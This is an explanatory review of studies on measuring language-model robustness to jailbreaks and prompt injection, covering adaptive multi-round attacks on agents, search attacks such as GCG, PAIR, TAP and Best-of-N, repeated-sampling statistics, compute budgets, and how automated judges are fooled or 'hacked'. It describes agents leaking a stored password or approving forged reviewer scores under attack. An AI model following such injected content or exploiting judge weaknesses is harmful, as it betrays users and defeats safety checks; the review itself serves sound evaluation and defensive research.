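In their ICML paper *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared an attack's first attempt with its later ones. They studied prompt injection and similar attacks on AI agents, so their figures are not jailbreak rates. In each of 21 scenarios, an agent has a job, such as reviewing expenses or answering support tickets, and an attacker model controls part of what the agent reads. The attacker succeeds if, for example, the agent reveals a protected password or approves something it should reject. Code usually checks the agent's output to determine whether the attack succeeded.

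The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the agent's earlier replies, but the agent starts each round afresh, as if the attacker had opened a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests in total. Jain and colleagues then calculated what the success rate would have been if they had stopped counting at an earlier round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
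|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The Jain and colleagues abstract on the ICML website gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, from an earlier version of the analysis.) If only the first round had counted, three models would have had almost perfect scores. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

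The first round differs slightly from a static benchmark because the attacker writes new text for each contest. But the comparison is unusually well controlled, because every row uses the same contests and scoring. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without letting them see their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see this history won 13.

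The order of the top two models is unsettled. Opus has a lower rate than GPT-5.4 only in the last row, where the difference between 25 successes against Opus and 30 against GPT-5.4 is well within chance. A broader check that also counts protected information inside a refusal finds 48 successes against Opus and 34 against GPT-5.4.

Opus and Gemini also have opposite weaknesses that the average hides. When Jain and colleagues repeated two of the scenarios with more contests, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3. In the other scenario, the attacker forged new reviewer scores for a conference paper, which fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none.

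If a tester saved successful attacks and reused them as a fixed test, the model they were found on would tend to look worst. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time on the other two. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks found on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

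These rates assume that the attacker can keep starting new sessions. When the agent remembered earlier rounds, the success rate in three selected scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. This memory helps protect some products, but it doesn't help where an attacker can open as many accounts as they like.

### Jailbreaks on newer Claude models

The most detailed comparison of jailbreaks on 2026 models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, using three methods. The first applied six fixed, ready-made disguises to every request. The second had an attacker model rewrite each request once to be more persuasive, without seeing any reply. The third was TAP, the tree search. An attack counted as successful only if at least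 four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the reply was harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rates in the first row are per attempt, and each request received six attempts, so they slightly understate how well the fixed disguises worked. If every success had been on a different request, the fixed disguises would have worked on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. The tree search still succeeded at least eight times as often against Opus 4.8 and over twenty times as often against Fable 5.

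Here the fixed test ranked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same order as the search did, but its estimate of the size of the risk was wrong. A single persuasive rewrite, with no search, exposed a weakness in Fable 5.1 almost as large as the one the tree search found. A static benchmark could include such rewrites.

Franco argues that much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes from how often it gives no reply. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the prompts in the TAP and persuasion tests, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the TAP prompts that each model answered, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. This helps explain the result, but it seems wrong to discount the refusals, because a criminal gains nothing from an empty reply. The unadjusted rate is therefore the better measure of resistance to jailbreaks, though it doesn't show whether the model also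 refuses legitimate users.

Two other details weaken the comparison with Fable 5.1. Franco attacked it later than the others and with a newer attacker model, so part of the apparent decline may come from a better attack. Fable 5.1's place below Opus 4.8 also depends on the judging rule. If agreement from one or two of the five judges had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have come last.

### When every model fails, or none does

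Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, tested 36 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, with an evolutionary search derived from the same kind of prompt optimisation as GEPA. The search succeeded on every behaviour against every model, with a median of 24 queries, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They also warn that their judge both guided the search and determined when it stopped, so the 100% success rate means that the search eventually found a reply the judge accepted.

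Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed prompt injection tests no longer distinguish between leading models, because nearly all of them have learned to resist the tests. Their swarm of attacking agents did reveal differences. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the swarm in most scenarios, but within 150 queries it succeeded in 95% of scenarios against the open-weight model Kimi K3 and in 99% against GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash.

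They did not run a fixed attack on the same scenarios, so the size of the gap between fixed and optimised attacks is unknown. The swarm's success also depends a great deal on the conditions. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in nearly all of these scenarios, but a version of it broke the same model in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the AgentDojo test, Google's external defences were on, the attacker model was weaker, and the search had 25 queries.

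### Rankings of many models

Four models are too few to establish how often optimisation changes a ranking. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares 24 models on established safety tests and on newly generated prompts chosen partly for their difficulty. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (τ = −0.016).

Most of the disagreement came from the makeup of the established average, not from harder prompts. That average combined nine tests that measured two different things, only one of which was whether a model refuses harmful requests. When the comparison included only the refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. Even then, about 46 of the 276 pairs among the 24 models changed places, assuming no ties. A ranking from fixed refusal tests therefore gives the broad order fairly well but is a poor guide to the order of two particular models. The new prompts were not optimised against each model, so a full search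 might reorder more pairs.

Rankings can change without any optimisation. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) kept the attack text the same but moved it from the data an agent's tools return to the tools' descriptions. It reports that 15 of 78 pairs of models swapped places when the ranking used the worse of the two positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions can also swap models with similar scores, although the safest and least safe of its six models kept their places. A change of order after optimisation is therefore good evidence of a hidden weakness only if the change in scores is large, as it was for Qwen.

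## How much of the difference comes from extra attempts and extra compute?

A search that may send 90 prompts has up to 90 chances to succeed, while a static benchmark usually tries each request once. Some of the gap between their scores would therefore appear even if the search's prompts were no better than the benchmark's. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes this point about attacks that run over several messages, where a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about how to continue the conversation, or a larger budget.

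### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula that described PAIR's attacker model applies to any repeated test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01 and K is 392, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate of 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392. The table shows the result for other values.

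| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 50 attempts will produce a false success on about 40% of the behaviours that the model always refuses.

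### One reply against the best of 392

The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. In 2023 Huang, Gupta and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided search, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

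For their own attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the judge decided whether that one was a success. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and collected one reply to the final prompt. The 89% for their attack is therefore close to a best-of-392 score, while GCG's 31% comes from a single reply. If every request had the same chance of success per reply, a chance below 0.6% would be enough to produce the 89%.

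Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one. They suggest a fairer test would have taken the best of 392 prompts from GCG's 500 steps. GCG's score on that test is unknown, but it would probably not have been below 31%.

The best-of-K score better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker, who can keep asking until something works. The one-shot score better reflects how often a given prompt works, which matters if people share the prompt and use it once. The two scores can differ widely for the same prompt. For example, the text prompts that succeeded in Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N attack worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini Pro and 46% on Claude Sonnet.

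### Why the average chance is not enough

A model's one-shot ASR can't simply be put into the formula as p to predict its ASR after more attempts, because the chance of success differs between requests. For example, two models could both have a one-shot ASR of 20%. The first has a 20% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, while the second always answers a fifth of the requests and never answers the rest. After 49 attempts per request, the first model has an ASR of almost 100%, and the second still has 20%.

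Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they repeated the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 7B and 13B, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly for others that had been close to zero. The best-of-49 score still rose a great deal, because a small chance of success on each attempt becomes much larger over 49 attempts. The settings that Huang and colleagues presented as a weakness in the models mattered mainly because of how the 2023 experiment counted successes.

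Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100. The obvious method underestimates the risk. It measures each request's success rate over the 100 attempts, uses that rate to calculate the request's chance of succeeding within 1,000, and averages the results. A request that failed all 100 times therefore gets an estimated chance of zero for any number of attempts, although its true chance may be 1 in 500 per attempt.

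Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This leads to a simple rule for extending a result from n attempts to N:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here α is a number estimated from the first n attempts. If α is 0.4, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of requests still holding out to about 40% of what it was. A model with an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts would reach 84% after 1,000 and 94% after 10,000. (The paper states at one point that risk grows fastest when α is small, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

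In tests with three attacks, two target models and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests, the rule's predictions of the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. For random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 93%, while the rule predicted 89% and the obvious method 77%.

The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts, so one-shot scores don't reliably show which attack is stronger with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text beat random text changes when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the trained model.

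*Escaping Alignment*, which disputed Best-of-N's power law, fits a different distribution to the chances of success, in which α rises slowly with the number of attempts. If that is right, a rule with a fixed α will make models look more robust at very large budgets than they are. The paper's distribution, fitted to 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results for 10,000 variations well on open models with up to 9 billion weights. Feng and colleagues checked their rule only up to 1,000.

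*Escaping Alignment* also distinguishes between trying new variations of a prompt and repeating the same ones. A tester can send 1,000 variations once each, or ten variations 100 times each. Some variations have almost no chance of working however often the tester repeats them, so for the same number of replies, new variations will do at least as well on average. A result "after 1,000 attempts" is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the tester sent each variation.

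### What share of the gap extra attempts explain

Chu and colleagues reported a one-shot ASR of 31% for plain requests on Llama 2 7B. The best of their 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, give or take four points, counting the best of about 50 attempts. Their 160 requests turned out to include many harmless ones. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times with no jailbreak, the ASR was 83%. Most of the other jailbreak methods were below 60% on this model, so they did worse than repeating the plain requests.

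On these figures, repetition accounts for 52 points of the 57-point gap between the plain requests and the best jailbreak, about nine tenths. This share is probably near the top of the range. The two studies used different judges, and the repeated requests used more random sampling. The list also included harmless questions, which a model may well answer on the second or third try, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

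In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues used a better list, the first 100 requests in HarmBench, and a strict judge based on StrongREJECT. They ran five existing attacks against four small open models, saved the prompt from every step, and collected many replies to each. These are the attack success rates of GCG after 250 steps, counting either one reply to the final prompt or the best of 50.

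| Target model | One reply | Best of 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after it starts to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |

Llama 3.1 is the weakest model in the table when judged on one reply, but Gemma is the weakest when judged on the most harmful of 50. Beyer and colleagues explain that severely harmful replies are rare but more common from Gemma. The extra training on Llama 2 looks like an excellent defence when one reply is sampled and a mediocre one when 50 are.

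Beyer and colleagues also sent plain requests to Llama 3.1, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Repeating a plain request 50 times gave an ASR of 46%, compared with 37% for GCG with a single reply. GCG with 50 replies reached 79%, which is 33 points higher than plain repetition. Repetition alone therefore explains at most 58% (46 out of 79) of GCG's lead over a static test, and less if some plain requests would have succeeded the first time.

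Even this comparison favours the search, because it matches the number of replies but not the computation. One GCG step takes roughly as much computation as 92 replies, so 250 steps take as much as about 23,000 replies. Repeating the plain request only 1,000 times already gave an ASR of 65% on Llama 3.1. With equal computation, GCG's advantage would therefore be at most 14 points.

Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step of several attacks with the prompt each attack started with. Only GCG's prompts clearly improved, while PAIR's, which an attacker model rewrites, improved a little. The other attacks succeeded largely because they made several attempts, though one of them, AutoDAN, starts from handwritten templates that were already so effective on two of the models that there was little left to improve. GCG's improvement came mainly from fewer refusals. When a model did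 comply, its replies were about as harmful at the end of the search as at the start.

In some experiments, however, repetition explains almost none of the difference. Sampling fifty replies raised GCG's ASR against Circuit Breakers only to 11%, whereas attacks designed for that defence succeeded on every behaviour. In Jain and colleagues' contests, attackers who could not see the results of their earlier attempts never won. Luck also explains little of the large increases that Shamsi and colleagues found for Qwen and Llama, because one system prompt had to work for all the requests, so a lucky reply to one of them could barely change the score.

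Extra attempts can therefore explain from almost none to about nine tenths of a gap, depending on the model, the requests and the attack. It's hard to say where Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results fall in this range. A fixed attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would look harmless if sent once, but it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 independent attempts, the search's limit.

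A tester can measure how much of the difference comes from extra attempts by scoring the model on the same behaviours with the fixed prompts sent once, with the same prompts sent as many times as the search is allowed, and with the search. The rise from the first score to the second comes from extra attempts, and any further rise to the third comes from better prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for anyone who proposes a new jailbreak method and reports a best-of-K score, and suggest Best-of-N as a tougher alternative. Such a baseline seems just as necessary for anyone who reports a gap between static and search-based tests of a model.

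### Counting compute instead of attempts

Attacks given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of compute. A template attack, which inserts a request into a prewritten prompt that disguises it, runs the target model once per step, while GCG in its usual form runs it hundreds of times. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, adding up those of the target model, the judge, and the attacker model if there was one. A language model needs about 2 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) operations to process a text, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 trillion for 250 tokens.

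Their main tool is the risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, from one to ten, they calculated the average compute spent per request, with each attack stopping as soon as it succeeds, and the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. Plotting this success rate against compute shows how much an attacker gains from each additional unit of compute. They summarised each curve by the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%, which is infinite if it never does within the ten steps. These are the results on HarmBench, in trillions of operations per request.

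| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |
| Tulu 3 8B after its first stage of fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, fully trained | 504 | 72 | 26 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that use a lot of compute and hardly at all against those that use little. GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

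But the figures of 20 and 2.8 partly reflect how compute was counted. The 7B model takes about 14 times as much compute to run as the 0.5B model, so GCG would use far more on it even if both models were equally easy to jailbreak. For templates, nearly all of the compute goes to the judge, a model with 8 billion weights that reads around 2,000 tokens per reply. The judge uses the same amount whatever the target's size, and an attacker who read the replies in person would not need the judge.

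The compute times are also short in absolute terms. A ten-step GCG run on 200 behaviours took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per behaviour, while PAIR and the templates took 10 to 20 seconds. None of these models would delay an attacker with a rented card for long, and a 20-fold difference in compute time matters only if the attacker is unwilling to use the larger amount.

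The curves are most useful for comparing versions of the same model, which take the same compute to run. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B less robust to GCG. Against PAIR, the training helped only at larger budgets, and the original model was more robust at small ones, so a test at a single budget would have shown only one of these results. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that GCG did better against the safety-trained version because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of tokens.

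The Tulu results are perhaps more worrying for developers. The model was hardest to jailbreak after the first stage of fine-tuning, on example answers. Two further stages, which trained it on people's preferences and then rewarded answers that a program could check, left it easier to jailbreak with all three attacks. PAIR's success rate rose from 42% to 79%, and the templates' from 50% to 90%. Developers usually release the last version, so a safety test on an earlier one can be badly out of date.

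Protection also varied between subjects. In the safety-trained Qwen3 model, reaching 50% success on harassment took about five times as much compute as on cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the templates achieved more success per unit of compute after the safety training than before it. An average over all behaviours does not show these differences, which matter because attackers will generally care about one subject.

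All of these are small open models. The GCG runs were so short that "Not reached" in the GCG column means only that ten steps were too few. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not tailor the attacks to the models' defences, and they accept that doing so would probably reduce the number of operations needed. Arithmetic operations are an imperfect measure of effort against a commercial model, since its users pay by the token and the company may close their accounts.

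### Does every model have a prompt that works?

Compute would matter less if a developer could build a model that no prompt defeats. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, tries to prove that this is impossible. NIST announced the published version in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

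The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof of it.

1. The set of prompts that a policy forbids is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
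2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then prints x. The number n takes up only as much room in the program as its digits, so if n is large enough, the program is shorter than n.
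4. If this program ever printed x, then a program shorter than n would have printed x, and the statement would be false. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never accept it, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy, by Vassilev's definition, "deems unacceptable and blocks".

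A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. It is a finite set of guardrails, so the four steps of the proof apply to it, yet no prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but the proof does not require the system to be useful. A theorem about chatbots would need to assume that the system must also answer legitimate requests, and then show that no set of rules can separate them from harmful ones.

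Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. It has the additional problem that the program in step 3 must contain the checker. If the checker is a neural network with billions of weights, the program is longer than any prompt the model can read, and n must be larger than the program's length. The statement in step 2 is then false for every prompt the model accepts, since a program can always print a prompt by including it in full, and the contradiction never arises.

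The practical claim is much more plausible than the proof. Vassilev also argues informally that language is too ambiguous for fixed rules. For example, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use, and the words alone may not show which of them is asking. The history of broken defences supports the practical claim better than Gödel's theorem does, but it covers only the defences built so far and can't rule out a better one.

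Whether or not Vassilev is right that every useful model has a prompt that defeats it, the natural thing to measure is how much effort it takes to find one. If he is right, models can differ only in how hard that prompt is to find. If some model has no such prompt, testers still cannot show this by trying every prompt, and can only report how much effort they spent without success. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

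Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by how much work it takes to try every key, since anyone can break an ordinary cipher that way. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow this idea. It would also help with tests that every model fails. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, for instance, the number of queries each model withstood might have produced a ranking.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect in a way that favours the attacker. Testers measure the effort needed for the easiest attack they know, and a better attack can reduce it without any change to the model, as newer attacker models did in the tests that Kurakin and colleagues ran on Gemini. Finding a jailbreak also takes much more effort than reusing one. A prompt that took thousands of queries to discover may work for everyone who copies it until the developer notices, and Vassilev warns that a weakness found in one company's system soon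 leads to attacks on other systems that share it. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks protects a model only if each one is useful to few people or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

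## Can the automated judge be trusted when the search optimises against it?

A search that sends hundreds of prompts gives the judge hundreds of replies to misread. Extra attempts tend to make up for harmful replies the judge misses. If a judge misses half of all harmful replies and a search has produced ten for one behaviour, the chance that it misses all ten is about 0.1%, assuming the misses are independent. But false alarms accumulate, because one flagged reply is enough to count the behaviour as a success. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that if a judge ever flags harmless replies, the attack success rate (ASR) approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, however weak the attack.

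A search can exploit the judge's mistakes, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) calls "judge hacking". Best-of-N does this by accident, since it draws many samples and keeps any that the judge flags. Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG is more exposed because it optimises for the judge's score. It may find prompts whose replies the judge overrates, which is easier than finding prompts whose replies are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues put PAIR among the attacks that don't use the judge, but PAIR continues until a judge reports a success, so it should at least collect false alarms as Best-of-N does.

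### What judge errors do to a score

Let a be the share of replies that are truly harmful. The judge flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of those, and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the harmless ones. The harmless replies make up 1 − a of the total, so when each request gets one reply,

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. In their example, half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but one model scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates, shown here for 1,000 replies per model.

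| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless replies flagged | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| All replies flagged | 460 | 600 |
| Verdicts that are right | 800 | 800 |

The judge is more likely to label model B's replies harmful, perhaps because of how B writes. Chouldechova and colleagues report a similar case with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of giving safe answers that two different judges often misclassified as harmful. The judges seldom made this mistake with other models.

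The formula also shows that false alarms matter most for the safest models. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time will score 5.9%, and about five in six of the flagged replies will be harmless. A judge may therefore be useless for comparing the safest models even if it is good enough to compare weaker ones.

### The same replies under different judges

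Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data. One was HarmBench's classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models that Gao asked for a yes or no. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall (or TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column is derived from Gao's figures.

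| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Three people labelled each reply, and by majority vote 45% were harmful. The ASR for the same set of replies ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have improved their recall.

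Newer small models disagree just as much. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights to judge whether each reply complied with the request. The reported ASR of one improved version of GCG was 6% with one model as judge and 88% with another. Davis and colleagues reran every attack for each judge, so part of the gap could come from differences between runs.

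Better judging methods reduce the errors. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six methods, five of them using the same 27-billion-parameter model, on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best method, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless replies. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with 90% and 93% agreement.

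JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies were harmful. Of the replies that the method flagged, 35% were harmless.

Even the lowest of these error rates is high for a long search. The second set contains no refusals, so JADES's 3.9% applies to harmless replies that seem to engage with the request. If the errors were independent, a search that produced fifty such replies would have an 86% chance of at least one false success.

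### Near-chance accuracy on flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues' results look much worse than Mu's. They ran five attacks on each of four open models (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), using 100 HarmBench behaviours. The attacks were plain requests sent repeatedly, GCG, the judge-guided version of GCG, Best-of-N and PAIR. StrongREJECT's trained judge scored all the replies, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. The labellers used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies, and outside labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the other 4,272.

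Schwinn and colleagues give conflicting figures for the size and makeup of this set. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total given in the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* on the ICML website, but one passage of the paper gives 6,442. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, yet describes the harmful ones as 78% of the total and the harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that higher labels on the 1 to 5 scale were rarer. In that case, nearly four in five of the labelled replies were false alarms by StrongREJECT's judge.

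They then drew 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On average the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's replies to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Changing the score at which a judge flags a reply did not help, because the scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

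HarmBench's classifier was right about 90% of the replies in Gao's test and 88% of those in Mu's first set, while Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy was near chance. The choice of replies probably explains much of this difference. Gao's and Mu's first sets include replies that are easy to judge, such as plain refusals. Schwinn and colleagues kept only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged, then balanced them so that half were its mistakes. Replies that fool one judge are likely to fool others. The near-chance result therefore applies to doubtful replies, not to everything a model writes. Poor accuracy on the flagged replies is still a serious problem because they decide a search's score.

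The study provides little evidence about how much harm StrongREJECT's judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had rated safe. Excluding these replies also weakens the study's finding that replies did not become more harmful as the attacks went on. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that this filter had already removed most of the refusals from the early steps, leaving a smaller increase in harmfulness to observe.

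In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. This criticism applies to studies that run Best-of-N with only an automated judge, without the human checks that Hughes and colleagues used.

### When the judge's score is the goal

Limbach and colleagues trained an attacker model, IHO, to write prompts whose replies score highly with StrongREJECT. If a search can learn a judge's mistakes, IHO's gains should be larger when scored by StrongREJECT than by a judge not used in training. The researchers scored the attacker before and after training on 40 held-out behaviours, using both StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier. These are the attack success rates (ASRs).

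| Target model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50% → 80% | 88% → 88% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| The same, with a filter | 20% → 57% | 30% → 35% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Llama 2 7B with continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a filter | 30% → 65% | 65% → 70% |

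By both judges' scores, training made the attack much stronger against the two adversarially trained models. Against Circuit Breakers, the gain is 47 points with StrongREJECT but only 10 points, or four behaviours, with HarmBench's classifier. The classifier was more lenient before the attack was trained, which left less room for a gain, but it started at only 50%, so this can't explain the whole difference. Limbach and colleagues conclude that judge hacking has limited effects. That seems fair for the adversarially trained models but less certain for Circuit Breakers.

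They also had one of the authors label replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or target model each came from. They report that automated judges can overestimate the ASR "by up to 213%". That figure is for the untrained attacker against Circuit Breakers, where the ASR was 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviours) according to the judge and 11.7% (7 of 60) according to the human labels. IHO still did clearly better than the untrained attacker after correction. But with a single annotator, there is no way to estimate how often the human labels were wrong.

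A search can also raise its score from a judge by making milder requests. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacker model in the same way against Circuit Breakers, its average harm score on held-out behaviours rose from 0.014 to 0.046, but fewer replies passed 0.8. They suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for milder content, which got slightly harmful answers more often.

### Correcting for false successes

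If people label a sample of the flagged replies, a tester can estimate the judge's precision and use it to correct the ASR. Suppose a flagged reply is truly harmful with probability p, and a search has collected K flagged replies for one behaviour. Each is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all K are false alarms with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one is a real jailbreak is

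1 − (1 − p)^K

The corrected ASR is the average of this quantity over all behaviours, counting those with no flagged replies as zero. With p at 0.22, roughly the precision in Schwinn and colleagues' sample, one flagged reply gives a 22% chance of a real jailbreak, five give 71% and ten give 92%. If three behaviours have 0, 1 and 10 flagged replies, the uncorrected ASR is 67% and the corrected one is (0 + 0.22 + 0.92)/3, or 38%. Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the precision, which is the same correction with K fixed at 1.

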